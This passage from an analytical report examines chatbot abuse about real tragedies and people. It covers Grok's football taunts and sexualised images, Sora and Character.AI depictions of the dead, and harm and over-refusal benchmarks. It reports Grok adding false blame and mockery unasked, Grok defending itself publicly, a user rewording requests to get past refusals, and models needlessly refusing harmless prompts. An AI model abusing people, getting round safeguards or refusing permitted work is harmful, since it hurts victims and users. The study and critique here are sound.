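| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | 0.58 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| Mistral Large | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.17 |

Grok 4.3 did badly on offensive language and on celebrating suffering, the two categories most like the requests of March 2026. A buyer who looked only at the totals would miss this, because Grok looks fairly cautious overall. It refused nearly all requests for defamation, and only Claude Haiku 4.5 has a higher total in the table.

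The high score for defamation is only partly reassuring, because the test requests make their harmful aim clear. A model can recognise them more easily than a request for a roast that mentions an invented crime in passing, as the one about Diogo Jota did.

Most of the other models also did worse on celebrating suffering than on harassment, although nearly every company in the 2024 study had a rule against it. Mistral's terms explicitly prohibited denying events such as the Holocaust, and Mistral Large scored 0.03. But each risk in the celebrating suffering category contributes only eight requests, which are translations of the same two, so a score probably depends on a few dozen answers. Several of the models were already old when they were tested, and SpaceXAI has since released newer versions of Grok.

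Two models missing from the table, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, scored a perfect 1.00 overall. Filters on the companies' developer interfaces blocked every request before it reached either model, so the scores are not evidence about the models themselves. They are also hard to interpret as evidence about the filters, which may have reacted to the pattern of the test, since they blocked even requests for the kind of medical, legal and other specialist advice that chatbots routinely give. The benchmark also contains no harmless requests for comparison, so a filter that blocked everything would score 1.00 too.

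Other benchmarks draw the boundaries of abuse differently, which affects whether football supporters are covered at all:

- *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024) limits its hate category to people targeted for protected or sensitive characteristics, and leaves out those targeted for their profession or politics. An industry consortium, MLCommons, runs this benchmark and has since replaced this version with one called AILuminate.
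- *UniSAFE* (2026), a test for models that handle both text and pictures, counts the humiliation of individuals and "non-protected groups" as harassment, which would include a club's supporters.
- *SALAD-Bench* (2024) has 550 questions about harassing, threatening or bullying an individual, 269 about defaming someone, and 368 in a category called "Enjoying someone else's pain".
- SORRY-Bench has 440 requests under four themes, which *Evaluation Faking* (2025) lists as hate speech, help with crimes or torts, inappropriate topics and unqualified advice.

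Requests for jokes need separate attention because a grader can miss abuse presented as humour. *Harm or Humor* (2026) includes jokes whose offence is obvious only to people who understand them. Most of the earlier collections it lists leave such jokes out. A reader who doesn't understand the taunt "always the victims" could miss its offence in the same way.

Campaign groups tend to test one subject in depth. The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that fights antisemitism, held more than 25,000 chats with six chatbots between August and October 2025. ADL's *Six Leading AI Models Show Varied Ability to Detect and Counter Antisemitism* (2026) says the tests imitated average users rather than bad actors. According to the news agency JNS, Claude scored 80 out of 100, ChatGPT 57, DeepSeek 50, Gemini 49, Llama 31 and Grok 21.

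Grok therefore came last in one comparison and near the top in the other. Neither ranking measures how abusive a chatbot is in general. The ADL tested an earlier version of Grok on different subjects, and it gave more credit to models that explained why they refused, so a model that only refused would do better on *AIR-BENCH Live*. The ADL's choice of subjects is also open to dispute, because it counts hostility to Zionism as antisemitism and many people do not.

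In the ADL's testing, the chatbots rebutted Holocaust denial and other old antisemitic claims better than they handled extremist material. They did best when they answered survey questions and worst when they summarised documents, and some summaries gave arguments for a hateful theory without any sign that it was false. As with the misleading notes about medicines, a model may reject a false claim when asked about it directly and still repeat it in another task. But Holocaust denial is among the best-known falsehoods in the world, so models may be less reliable at rejecting false blame for a British football disaster.

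### What models write after their safeguards fail

*HarmProfile* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines what models write when they comply with harmful requests, which refusal benchmarks do not measure. It sorts 80,539 harmful texts from 23 models in 13 families into 15 categories. Every model produced texts in every category, including harassment, defamation and impersonation, which has 3,994 texts, about 5 per cent of the total.

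None of these texts came from ordinary users' requests. The collection shows what a model can write once its safeguards have failed, but we cannot use it to estimate how likely a user who asks for abuse is to get it.

Ma and colleagues gave each model a harmfulness score *H* in each category, the average of two measures:

*H* = 0.5 × grade + 0.5 × win rate

The grade comes from an automatic scorer called StrongREJECT, which rates how harmful a text is from 0 to 1. For the win rate, another model compares ten of the tested model's texts with texts from three competitors and picks the more harmful one each time. A model with an average grade of 0.70 that wins 60 per cent of its comparisons gets an overall score of 0.65. Overall scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.70.

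Half of this score comes from win rates in comparisons between models, which would stay the same if every model's output became equally less cruel. GPT-4o-mini judged these comparisons, and it is a small and fairly old model that may be unable to identify why a phrase would hurt a survivor. The two measures were also only moderately correlated (0.41).

The judge's instructions are a bigger problem for assessing abuse about real tragedies. They define the more harmful text as the one with more "actionable dangerous information", and the judge must also consider how specific and complete it is. This definition makes sense for bomb-making, but it ranks a detailed plan to harass someone as more harmful than a single cruel sentence about a dead child, because the sentence contains no information that anyone could act on.

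The models did worst in different categories. Grok 4.1 Fast scored 0.87 for helping people get round safeguards but 0.35 for reproducing copyrighted work. GLM-5.1, a Chinese model, scored 0.91 for financial scams and 0.47 for dehumanising groups of people. Grok's harassment contained more sexual insults and slurs, whereas GLM, Google's Gemma and MiMo, another Chinese model, tended to degrade their targets and compare them to rubbish or filth. DeepSeek wrote step-by-step guides to harassment, and Kimi made up realistic personal details. An operator filtering these texts would need different examples for each model.

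The sample includes no Claude model and only two OpenAI models, both among the company's smaller ones. Only nine models were tested on all 57 subcategories, and Grok was not one of them. Grok was tested on harassment but apparently not on defamation, the subcategory closest to the accusation against Jota.

When the researchers grouped the harassment texts by topic, the largest of the eight groups was abuse based on identity, with 472 of 1,792 texts. Other groups covered workplaces, online pile-ons and people's bodies. No group concerned disasters, the dead or the bereaved. The models may still be able to write such texts. In a separate experiment on hate speech, DeepSeek-V4-Flash stopped finding new topics after about 3,000 texts, but it wrote about all 100 missed topics that the researchers then gave it. A user who names a disaster also supplies a missing topic.

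Ma and colleagues also examined how a model's capability relates to the harmful content it writes. They measured capability by ratings on LMArena, a site where people vote on which of two chatbots gave the better answer. More capable models covered a wider range of harmful topics and wording, and the correlation was statistically significant (*r* = 0.55, *p* = 0.018). The correlation between capability and harmfulness was weaker and not significant (*r* = 0.35, *p* = 0.149).

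These results do not establish that capability affects diversity but not harmfulness. The *p*-values are consistent with a sample of about 18 models. With so few, the correlation between capability and harmfulness could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.14 to 0.70, so there may be no relationship, or one stronger than that between capability and diversity. More capable models also write more specific and complete text on any subject, which the judge's instructions count as harm. The result suggests that greater capability alone will not make models harmless, but it does not show that it makes them crueller.

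### Harmless requests that models refuse

A company could get a perfect score on a refusal benchmark by making its chatbot refuse everything. To catch this, researchers also test for over-refusal with harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, measured both errors in 21 models that anyone can download. Their results for four of them on one benchmark were:

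| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests that got unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|
| Airavata-7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |

Across all 21 models, those that often refused harmless requests were no more likely than others to refuse harmful ones. The correlation between wrongly refusing and wrongly complying was −0.032, practically zero. Airavata, a small Indian model, often made both errors, while Qwen rarely made either.

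Once an operator has chosen a model and a filter, setting the filter's threshold involves a trade-off between letting abuse through and blocking acceptable replies, but the comparison suggests that better training can reduce both errors at once. This weakens the objection that a chatbot can avoid mocking the dead only by refusing to discuss them.

Some refusals seem to depend on a single word. Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.32 per cent of harmless prompts that referred to Jewish people, and its predecessor refused to respond to a user who said they were proud to be Jewish. Yet Llama-3.1-8B's refusals did not give Jewish people better protection. It gave unsafe answers to harmful prompts about them more often than to those about Muslims, although both rates were below 0.2 per cent. A model could similarly refuse a pupil's question about the Hillsborough inquests and then write a taunt about the disaster.

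These are mostly small, older models, and newer ones refuse far less. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) put 7,664 prompts to six models, including 5,914 harmless ones from over-refusal benchmarks. The models refused so few prompts from the established benchmarks that these tests now barely distinguish between models. However, the study counted blocks by companies' filters separately, and those also leave users without an answer.

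Cui, Yue and colleagues (2026) surveyed 45 stand-up comedians in *Refusal is Not Safety! Benchmarking Latent Safety Risks of LLM-Driven Content Humorization*. Of those who used AI, 31.4 per cent had run into a safety refusal, but only 5.7 per cent ran into them often. The percentages fit 11 and 2 people out of 35, all from one comedy community. Nobody checked whether the refused material was harmless.

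None of these results report harmless questions about real people or disasters separately. A model could answer almost every prompt in an over-refusal benchmark and still refuse to tell a victim's relative how the Munich crash happened. Over-refusal has declined overall, but how often it affects these questions is unknown.

### What a test for tragedy abuse would need

None of the benchmarks described above has a category for disasters, the recently dead or the bereaved. A specialised test may exist elsewhere, and companies may run private ones. Building such a test would not require new technology.

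The test should use real events, because a model has learned taunts and falsehoods about them, such as songs that rival supporters have sung about a stadium crush for thirty years. It has learned none about an invented event. The events should also differ in who was to blame. If every correct answer cleared the supporters, a model could pass by always clearing them, even though that would be wrong about Heysel.

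Many of the requests should name only a target. The reported requests about Manchester United and Rangers did not mention a disaster, and a benchmark that always names one would never test whether the model brings it up unasked. Each such request needs harmless counterparts that are as similar as possible. For the Munich air disaster, a set might look like this:

| Kind of request | Example | A good answer |
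|---|---|---|
| Names only a target | A post to offend Manchester United supporters | A joke about football, or a refusal, without the crash |
| Names the event | A joke about the crash | A refusal to mock the dead |
| Contains a false premise | A roast of the captain as the man who caused the crash | A correction, without the accusation |
| Harmless banter | A joke about the club's recent results | The joke |
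| Harmless question | Who was to blame for the crash? | An account of both inquiries |

Tests should report at least the share of answers that abuse someone and the share of harmless requests that the model refuses. They should also report mockery and false blame separately, because a model might get the facts right and still mock someone. Researchers should give the model each request along with the instructions and earlier posts that a reply bot would receive.

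A model's answers vary, so each request also needs many attempts. Testing 20 events with 20 attempts each would give 400 answers to requests that name only a target. If none were abusive, the upper limit on the true rate would be about 3 ÷ 400, or 0.75 per cent, by a common rule of thumb. A thousand such requests on X could still produce seven or eight abusive posts. The limit would be less certain if some events led to abuse much more often than others, so adding events would help more than adding attempts.

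People who know the events should grade the answers, at least until an automatic grader agrees with them closely. The five kinds of request would together produce 2,000 answers per model, which would take about 33 hours to read at a minute each. Survivors and relatives could help write the grading rules and identify taunts that outsiders miss, but it would be cruel to make them read all the answers. Historians and supporters of uninvolved clubs could do most of the grading.

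The requests would have to change from time to time, because a developer could train its chatbot on a published list of disasters and pass the test even if the chatbot would still mock the victims of later ones. When *AIR-BENCH Live* replaced the requests of 2024 with new ones for the same risks, Kimi K2's score on English requests fell from 0.81 to 0.62 and DeepSeek V3.2's from 0.69 to 0.49.

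## Where safeguards fail once a chatbot posts on a social platform

Refusal tests don't measure how many people read an abusive answer. Grok's replies on X are public, so an abusive answer there does more damage than the same answer in a private chat, and it tends to prompt similar requests.

### What publication changes

On X, a taunt about Hillsborough can reach people who survived the disaster or lost someone in it. Ian Byrne, the MP for Liverpool West Derby, was at Hillsborough in 1989. Inside World Football's *Grok’s offensive Man Utd and Liverpool posts condemned* reports that he was "deeply horrified" by Grok's posts and feared they would spread misinformation about the disaster. GOAL's *'Sickening'* quotes him as saying that the posts let lies "carry on in an industrial form".

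Some readers will probably take a claim about who caused the crush more seriously from Grok than from an anonymous rival fan, whose posts football supporters are used to discounting. Grok's account belongs to the same group as the platform, and people on X ask it to settle factual disputes.

A public reply also shows other users how to get one. It appears beneath the request that produced it, so anyone who reads the thread learns what to type and that it works. A small calculation with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose Grok complies with a share *c* of requests for abuse, and each abusive reply leads onlookers to make *m* further requests. One original request then produces *c* abusive replies on average, the copies it inspires produce *mc* times as many again, and so on. As long as *mc* is below 1, the total is

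*c* ÷ (1 − *mc*)

If each abusive reply prompts an average of 1.5 new requests (*m*) and the chatbot complies with 60% of requests (*c*), each original request leads to 6 abusive replies. If better training cuts *c* to 40%, each leads to only 1, so reducing compliance by a third removes five-sixths of the abuse. In a private chat, where nobody else sees the reply and *m* is close to zero, the same improvement would remove only about a third. If *mc* is above 1, the requests multiply until people get bored or the operator steps in.

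Quick removal also helps by lowering *m*. A reply that disappears after ten minutes reaches fewer people who might imitate the request than one that stays up all night.

### How X dealt with the football posts

X had tightened Grok's safeguards only weeks before the football posts, after the scandal over sexualised images. Fernández told the Foreign Affairs Committee on 9 March that X had taken "a whole host of measures" to prevent a repeat and had been working towards "the most robust guardrails available". Thornberry then asked about Hillsborough. The measures were designed for pictures of undressed people, so a request for a written insult would not have triggered them, however robust they may have been.

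X or xAI could next have stopped the Hillsborough post after Grok wrote it and before it appeared. If either company ran a check at that point, the post passed it. Once the post was public, its removal depended on somebody noticing and complaining.

Press reports suggest that the Hillsborough post was public for between 14 and 30 hours. JOE's article of 1.36 p.m. on Sunday says that the post appeared on Saturday evening and that Liverpool was still trying to get it taken down. Harris reported the same at 2.40 p.m. Sports Illustrated says that later that day X removed the posts the clubs had complained about. The estimate assumes that "evening" means between 6 p.m. and midnight.

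On Monday 9 March, Inside World Football and GOAL both found that X had removed some of the abusive posts but that others were still visible. Neither outlet lists the remaining posts, so it is unclear whether X had judged them acceptable or had not looked at them.

None of these reports gives a view count. GOAL puts X's monthly users at about 570 million, but that is the size of the platform and not of the audience for a reply in one thread. Even without a count, it is possible to see why removal after 14 hours achieves little. Suppose that half the people who will ever see a reply see it in the first four hours, half of the rest in the next four, and so on. The share of the audience that has seen it after 14 hours is

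1 − 2^(−14/4) = 0.91

so removal spares only about 9 per cent of them. Real posts don't follow such a neat curve, and in this case the press coverage may have sent a second wave of readers to the thread.

Who complained also matters. Two of the richest football clubs in the world asked X to act, and Harris reports that X deleted the posts Sky News had flagged. Bereaved relatives have no press office to help them complain. Even Thornberry struggled to reach the company. She told Fernández that her committee had found one British employee, who was on maternity leave, and another contact that "really does sound like a bot". Fernández replied that this was an email address for his team and offered to take reports himself.

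X was able to look for bad posts without waiting for complaints. Fernández told the same hearing that X had begun manual and automated sweeps for posts about the war in Iran that broke its rules three hours after the first strikes, and that the sweeps had run around the clock ever since, so they were running on the weekend of the football posts. Searching Grok's replies would have been a far smaller job, since they all came from one account and many of the requests contained the same word.

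X or xAI may have begun filtering requests that contained the word "vulgar", which could explain why, as Harris reported on Sunday, requests for "vulgar" comments went unanswered. X announced no change to its protections that weekend, so this is a guess. Such a filter would have slowed the trend, because people were copying one another's wording, but it would not have stopped requests to offend a club's supporters if they were worded differently.

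Grok kept posting about the affair after the removals. Inside World Football quotes a reply which said that the posts had been removed after complaints, that Grok followed prompts "without added censorship" and that there had been "No initiation of harm on my end". This was the third explanation Grok's account had posted in two days, after those about protected groups and exaggerated banter. An operator dealing with a complaint from bereaved families would normally stop the account from arguing the case in public, but X apparently either did not try or did not succeed.

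At the hearing, Fernández said that X had "actioned those posts in accordance with our policies". When a platform says it has actioned a post, it can mean that it deleted the post, labelled it or showed it to fewer people. Fernández did not say how many posts X had actioned or how long it had taken, and no committee member asked.

### TikTok's account of scanning every upload

Ali Law, TikTok's representative at the 9 March hearing, told the Foreign Affairs Committee that automated tools check every video as a user uploads it, before anyone can see it. The tools look for nudity and other banned material and compare claims with a database of known conspiracy theories. If the result is uncertain, the video goes to a human moderator or to outside fact-checkers. While the fact-checkers work, TikTok keeps the video out of the "For You" feed, where most people watch, although users can still find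 it elsewhere.

According to Law, TikTok removes 90 per cent of misinformation before anyone views it and 95 per cent within two hours. These are the company's own figures, and they cover misinformation, so they don't show how well the tools would catch mockery of the dead.

Thornberry answered that this did not match the committee's experience. She cited the BBC World Service, which had found that disinformation about Moldova's 2025 election drew 23 million views on TikTok. Law's figures and the BBC's can both be right. If TikTok removed a million misleading videos and 90 per cent of them had no views, the other 100,000 would need an average of only 230 views each to reach 23 million. A percentage of videos is a poor measure of how many people saw them, because the few that get through can collect nearly all the views.

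Law also said that TikTok checks a video again once it becomes popular, for example at 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 views. The same approach would suit a reply bot. If one in 200 of Grok's replies reached 1,000 views, reviewers would have 5,000 to read out of every million, which would take about 83 hours at a minute each. These would be the replies with the largest audiences. But the review would come too late for a survivor who was among the first thousand readers, so it could only supplement a check before posting.

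Scanning uploads can miss text that the platform itself produces, a gap that bears directly on Grok. After the murder of three girls in Southport in July 2024, a false name for the attacker spread online. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, asked Law about TikTok's part in this. Law said that the name had appeared among the search terms TikTok suggests to users, and that the company regretted not acting faster. It had been focusing on videos at the time.

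No user had uploaded the suggestion, so a scan of uploaded videos could not have caught it. Grok's replies are a similar case. Platforms built their moderation around what users post, and it can miss text from a company's own software even when the written rules cover it.

### The sexualised images of real people

In late December 2025, users began tagging Grok under photographs of women and children and telling it to undress them, put them in bikinis or change their poses. Grok posted the altered pictures publicly. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026) examined 20,000 of Grok's images for AI Forensics, a European research group. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) analysed a much larger set for The New York Times and reported an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group.

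| Analysis | Images examined | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 20,000, from 25 December to 1 January | People in minimal attire | 53% |
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000, from 1 to 7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 20,000, from 29 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of men, women or children | About 65% |

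The shares differ mainly because the analyses used different definitions. The campaign group counted anyone in swimwear or underwear, including men. It has a long-running dispute with Musk, who sued it in 2023, but the newspaper used separate data and a narrower definition and still estimated 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. The higher estimate is about 3 million images over eleven days. Nolan (2026), in *U.K. investigation into X over allegedly illegal deepfakes*, cites another analysis that put the share at 85 per cent and the rate at 6,700 images an hour. That rate would give about 1.4 million in nine days, so the share is probably higher because the total number of images was much smaller, not because more of them were sexualised images.

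The campaign group's sample contained 101 sexualised images of children, from which it estimated that Grok had made about 23,000. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* gives the total number of images in the period as 4.6 million, and the arithmetic is

101 ÷ 20,000 × 4,600,000 = 23,230

The estimate is based on only 101 cases, so with sampling error alone the true number could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. Errors in judging a child's age from an altered photograph would widen that range.

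These figures are also the best evidence that public posting leads people to imitate what they see. On 31 December Musk shared a picture that Grok had made of himself in a bikini. Conger and colleagues found that Grok published 311,762 images in the nine days before his posts and more than 4.4 million in the nine days from 31 December, about fourteen times as many. Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026) also says that Musk promoted the trend. The holidays and the press coverage must have contributed something, but it is hard to believe that so many more people had the idea independently. The requests also changed as they spread. According to a timeline by Futurism, by 7 January users were having Grok put women in bikinis with swastikas on them.

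In the first days of January, X promised to deal with the problem, but heise online's *X fails to intervene* found that Grok was still making such images at midday on Saturday 3 January. On 8 January X limited Grok's image tools on the platform to paying users. This sharply reduced the number of images, but paying users could still undress people in images, and on 12 January Nolan reported that thousands of sexualised images were still appearing. On 14 January X said that Grok's account would no longer make images of real people in revealing clothing for any user, paying or not.

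The Centre for Information Resilience's *Grok'd* says a paywall has some merit because an operator can trace paying customers, but warns that without other safeguards the company merely makes money from the abuse. It adds that anyone could still use Grok's website without logging in.

AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that the share of images on X that showed people in minimal attire had fallen from about half to below 10 per cent by 13 and 14 January. The group takes this as a sign of new safeguards on X. However, most of the fall must have happened before X announced its general ban, which makes the cause less clear. Unannounced filters may explain it, and so may the paywall, if the people who wanted these images were less willing to pay than other users.

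X was slower to remove images that Grok had already posted. Engadget reports that 29 per cent of the sexualised images of children in the campaign group's sample were still public on 15 January, at least six days after Grok made them. Anyone with the direct link could still see some of the images X had removed. According to Nolan, women who complained about pictures of themselves told reporters that X had ignored them. By comparison, Liverpool's complaint about the Hillsborough post produced a result within a day.

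The restrictions on the public account did not extend to Grok's app or website. In February, Reuters reporters asked the chatbot to alter photographs and told it that the people in them were vulnerable or would be humiliated. The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* reports that it often complied, although the surge of such images on X had subsided by then. This was plainly a failure of the model or its instructions, because the requests did not hide the harm.

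In April, X's safety account repeated that the company strictly prohibited non-consensual explicit deepfakes. In June, WIRED's *Grok Is Still Hosting Sexualized Deepfakes of Famous Women* (2026) reported explicit images and videos of well-known women on Grok's website. The images and videos had their own pages, and users had posted links to some of Grok's output on X. After WIRED contacted the companies, the items became unavailable and the links disappeared. Similarly, in March, posts came down after a Sky News journalist flagged them.

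Some of June's findings were encouraging. Researchers told WIRED that filters introduced since January seemed to have reduced images that undress real people, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*. Fewer were appearing on X, and people who wanted to make them were complaining on Reddit about the filters. But a website that gives each image a shareable address is not really a private chat, and safeguards that cover only the public account will miss what users make elsewhere and link to.

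### Dead people on Sora and Character.AI

When OpenAI launched Sora, an app for making and sharing short AI videos, on 30 September 2025, it required users to get a living person's consent before putting them in a video. The rule did not cover "historical figures", and within days the app was full of videos of dead celebrities and political leaders, including some that mocked them. Zelda Williams, the daughter of the actor Robin Williams, asked people to stop sending her AI videos of her father, who died in 2014.

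Relatives of Martin Luther King Jr. objected as well. In mid-October OpenAI and King's estate announced that the company had paused videos of him after some users made disrespectful ones. OpenAI defended depicting historical figures but said that representatives of recently deceased people could ask it to block their likenesses.

The consent rule worked tolerably for living people but did not cover the dead. An opt-out helps a famous man's estate, which has lawyers and watches for misuse of his image, but the parents of a teenager who died in a stadium crush might not know the app exists. OpenAI could have blocked videos of all dead people by default until their families agreed, though this would also have blocked many harmless history videos. In March 2026 it announced that it would close the app, so its policy on the dead was not tested for long.

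Character.AI lets users create chatbots with a name, a picture and a personality for other people to talk to. In October 2024 Drew Crecente found one with the name and photograph of his daughter Jennifer, whose former boyfriend murdered her in Texas in 2006, when she was 18. The company deleted it after her uncle, a journalist, complained in public. Later that month journalists found chatbots that imitated Molly Russell, a British girl who took her own life at 14, and Brianna Ghey, whom two other teenagers murdered when she was 16. The company deleted these too. In 2025 the mother of Sewell Setzer, who died by suicide at 14 after long conversations with a Character.AI chatbot, learned that users had made chatbots of him.

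The conversations were private, but the characters were on public display, and a parent could come across one through an ordinary search. The character imitating Jennifer Crecente was described as knowledgeable and friendly, so it was not tragedy abuse as long as it stayed in that role. Her father was still distressed to find his murdered daughter's face on a product. A filter for insults would not have detected the imitation, but a check on names and photographs when a user creates a character might have, at least for people whose deaths were widely reported.

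Character.AI's rules already barred users from impersonating real people, but the company relied largely on reports to enforce them. In November 2025, in response to concerns about young users, it stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. The change did not protect bereaved families, because adults might still imitate their relatives.

### Failures of the model, the product and moderation

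Asking whether a failure would have happened in a different setting helps identify its cause. If the chatbot's reply would be abusive even in a private chat, the model or its instructions failed. If the reply hurts people because the software published it, or because a setting allowed something nobody had agreed to, the product failed. If it stayed up after the company knew about it or could easily have known, moderation failed.

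| Case | Model | Product | Moderation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Football posts | Wrote the taunts and apparently added false blame | Published them at once under Grok's name | Removed some posts after prominent complaints and left others |
| Sexualised images | Undressed real people on request | Posted the results publicly and left the app and website open | Left some images of children up for days |
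| Sora | Depicted the dead in degrading scenes | Required consent only for the living | Acted when families or estates objected |
| Character.AI | Played the dead person as told | Let users publish a character from a name and a photograph | Deleted characters once relatives or journalists had found them |

The models played only a small part in the last two cases. A system that can depict King giving a speech can also depict him doing something absurd, and a language model that plays a murdered girl is following its instructions. Better refusal training would have helped with the crudest requests, but the larger mistake was to let users make content about real dead people and wait for their families to object.

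In the football case the model's part is much larger, because it seems to have supplied the false accusation and, for Munich, perhaps the subject as well. But changing the product could have limited the damage without changing the model. In January 2026, sexualised images on X fell sharply within weeks, while Grok's app went on producing them. The drop on X evidently came from rules for the public account rather than from the model itself.

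X could apply the same idea to insults. When a user asks Grok for a vulgar post or a roast of a real person, Grok could answer in a private message. The user would still get his joke and could decide whether to publish it under his own name. Onlookers would not learn that the request worked, and the Hillsborough families would be no worse off than they are with any other chatbot. Some users would publish the abuse anyway, but the weekend's trend depended on strangers watching Grok respond, which they could not do if it replied privately. One objection is that Grok's public replies are what draw people to it on X. Conger and colleagues report that X's head of product said on 6 January that the previous few days had brought the highest engagement in the company's history. He did not mention the images, and other news may have contributed, but X earns money from attention and so has a reason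 to keep such replies public.

Musk has argued that other chatbots and editing tools can alter images just as Grok does. This is largely true of the models, but Grok differed in how it distributed the images. Conger and colleagues note that one of the largest forums for fake sexual videos of real people held 43,000 of them at its peak in 2023. Grok published more than ten times as many sexualised images every few days, although videos and still images are not directly comparable, and it did so in a place where the women in them were likely to come across them.

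The press does not appear to have reported a second wave of abuse about real tragedies by Grok or another major chatbot since March 2026. The closest later episode was the false accusation against Musk in August, which was abuse of a named person but did not involve a tragedy.

The lack of new reports could mean that xAI fixed the problem, that users moved on, or that journalists stopped covering it. A taunt in a thread with forty readers will not make the news, even if one of them lost a brother at Hillsborough. X could settle the question by publishing figures for Grok's own replies, separate from those for users' posts, that show how many it removes, why, and after how many views.

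## Is the chatbot only a tool? Who is responsible for abuse a user asked for

Grok wrote abuse about football disasters because users who wanted to offend asked for it. If those users had typed the same words themselves, nobody would have blamed the maker of their keyboards. Whether Grok's makers deserve more blame than a keyboard maker depends on what the chatbot added to the request, who published the result and what the company already knew.

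### The case for blaming the user alone

In March 2026, Reason, an American libertarian magazine, called Grok "merely a tool" and said it was nonsensical to hold X or Musk responsible for what users prompt it to do.

1. Grok posts nothing unless a user asks it to.
2. The maker of a tool does not answer for what other people do with it.
3. Therefore only the user answers for what Grok posts.

Reason also argues that adults should be free to make tasteless posts, and that a government that goes after platforms for carrying them suppresses lawful speech. This free speech argument is independent of the one about blame, since someone could think the user alone is to blame and still want the police to arrest him.

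The case for holding the user responsible is stronger than Reason's short article makes it. The user was the only person who meant to offend anyone. No employee read the Hillsborough post before it appeared, and a language model has no malice toward Liverpool. The user could also have prevented the post by not asking for it. A general-purpose tool is useful because its maker does not have to approve each use in advance. A company held responsible for every sentence its chatbot wrote would probably restrict it for everyone, including people who want help with a wedding speech.

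### X's policy on people who prompt Grok

In early January 2026, while users were using Grok to undress people in photographs, an X account called DogeDesigner wrote that blaming Grok was like blaming a pen for writing something bad. Musk replied that people who use Grok to create illegal content face the same consequences as people who upload it. Roboin's *Misuse of Grok image editing on X is surging* (2026) reports that X's safety account then repeated the rule for anyone "using or prompting" Grok. Those consequences include permanent suspension and, where necessary, a report to the authorities.

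The rule is partly sensible, because someone who has Grok make an illegal picture deserves no more leniency than someone who makes it with other software. But an uploader has normally seen what he uploads, while a user who tags Grok sees the reply only once it is public. The rule also covers only illegal content. The government spokesperson who condemned the football posts did not say they were illegal, so the rule may not have applied to the people who requested them.

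X does not consistently treat Grok as only a tool either. Fernández told MPs that X's rules apply to Grok's account as well as to users. In the transcript of the March hearing, the Foreign Affairs Committee's *Disinformation diplomacy* (2026), he promises that engineers will investigate, which they would have no reason to do if Grok were only a tool. He does not mention the people who had asked for the posts.

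### xAI's lawsuit against a user

In July 2026 xAI sued one of its users in a federal court in Texas. It alleges that Terry Harwood, a 67-year-old from South Carolina, used Grok to turn ordinary photographs of adults and children into sexual images. Engadget's *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes* dates the alleged use from 8 December 2025 to 18 February 2026. Harwood also faces criminal charges. He had not publicly responded to the lawsuit when The Next Web published *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*.

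The Next Web believed xAI's suit against Harwood was the first by an AI company against a user over what the company's own system produced. Tech Brew's *xAI sues a man for misusing Grok* cites a similar earlier case, Microsoft's 2024 suit against a group it accused of stealing access keys and hacking an image generator. Tech Brew saw no evidence that Harwood had hacked Grok.

xAI says that Grok refused Harwood's requests and that he kept rewording them until he got round its safeguards. If that is true, he deserves most of the blame for the images. But this reasoning would not help xAI with the football posts, because those users asked plainly and Grok complied.

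The company also wants Harwood to cover its losses if his alleged victims sue it. Under xAI's terms of service, users promise to pay for claims arising from their "User Content or Outputs" (Techdirt quotes the clause in full). Outputs are whatever Grok writes, so the clause applies regardless of who contributed what. Read literally, it means that if a user asked only for a post to offend Manchester United supporters and Grok brought up the Munich crash, the user would have to pay for a claim about the crash.

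Mike Masnick, who wrote Techdirt's article, has long argued that users, not platforms, should be held responsible for what users do. He still objected to this lawsuit, because Musk had laughed at and promoted the use of Grok to put people in bikinis. A reader replied below the article that making the user pay is "the logical conclusion of that stance". The reader is right that if only the user is responsible, only the user should pay. But Masnick's objection suggests that he does not quite believe only the user is responsible when the maker has encouraged the misuse.

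xAI's contract with a user can settle which of them pays, but not who wronged the person in the picture, who may never have agreed to that contract. Sometimes that person has an account too. Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued xAI in New York over sexualised images of her. xAI then sued her in Texas, alleging that she broke its terms by suing in New York, according to Law360's *X.AI Says Suit Against Mother Of Musk's Child Should Go On*.

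It is also unclear how often such terms are binding. Law360's *XAI Can't Send Grok User's Privacy Suit To Texas, Judge Says* reports that in August 2026 a federal judge in California found that Grok's sign-up and chat screens did not give users reasonably conspicuous notice of the terms. xAI has pointed to three judges who enforced a similar clause in X's terms, and an expert told the San Francisco broadcaster KQED that courts are "inconsistent" on the issue.

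### Did the user choose what Grok wrote?

The claim that Grok posts nothing unasked can mean either that Grok replies only when asked or that its replies contain only what the user asked for. Musk made the first claim about images on 14 January, writing in a post reproduced by the news site HODL FM that Grok does not generate them spontaneously but "only according to user requests". That claim is roughly true, but the argument for blaming the user alone depends on the second, which is often false.

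The user who called Diogo Jota a brother killer got the abuse he asked for. The user who wanted to offend Manchester United supporters apparently named no disaster, and Grok added the Munich crash. The second user is still to blame for wanting to hurt people, and anyone who follows English football could have guessed that Grok might bring up the crash. But he took a risk that Grok would mock the dead rather than deciding that it should.

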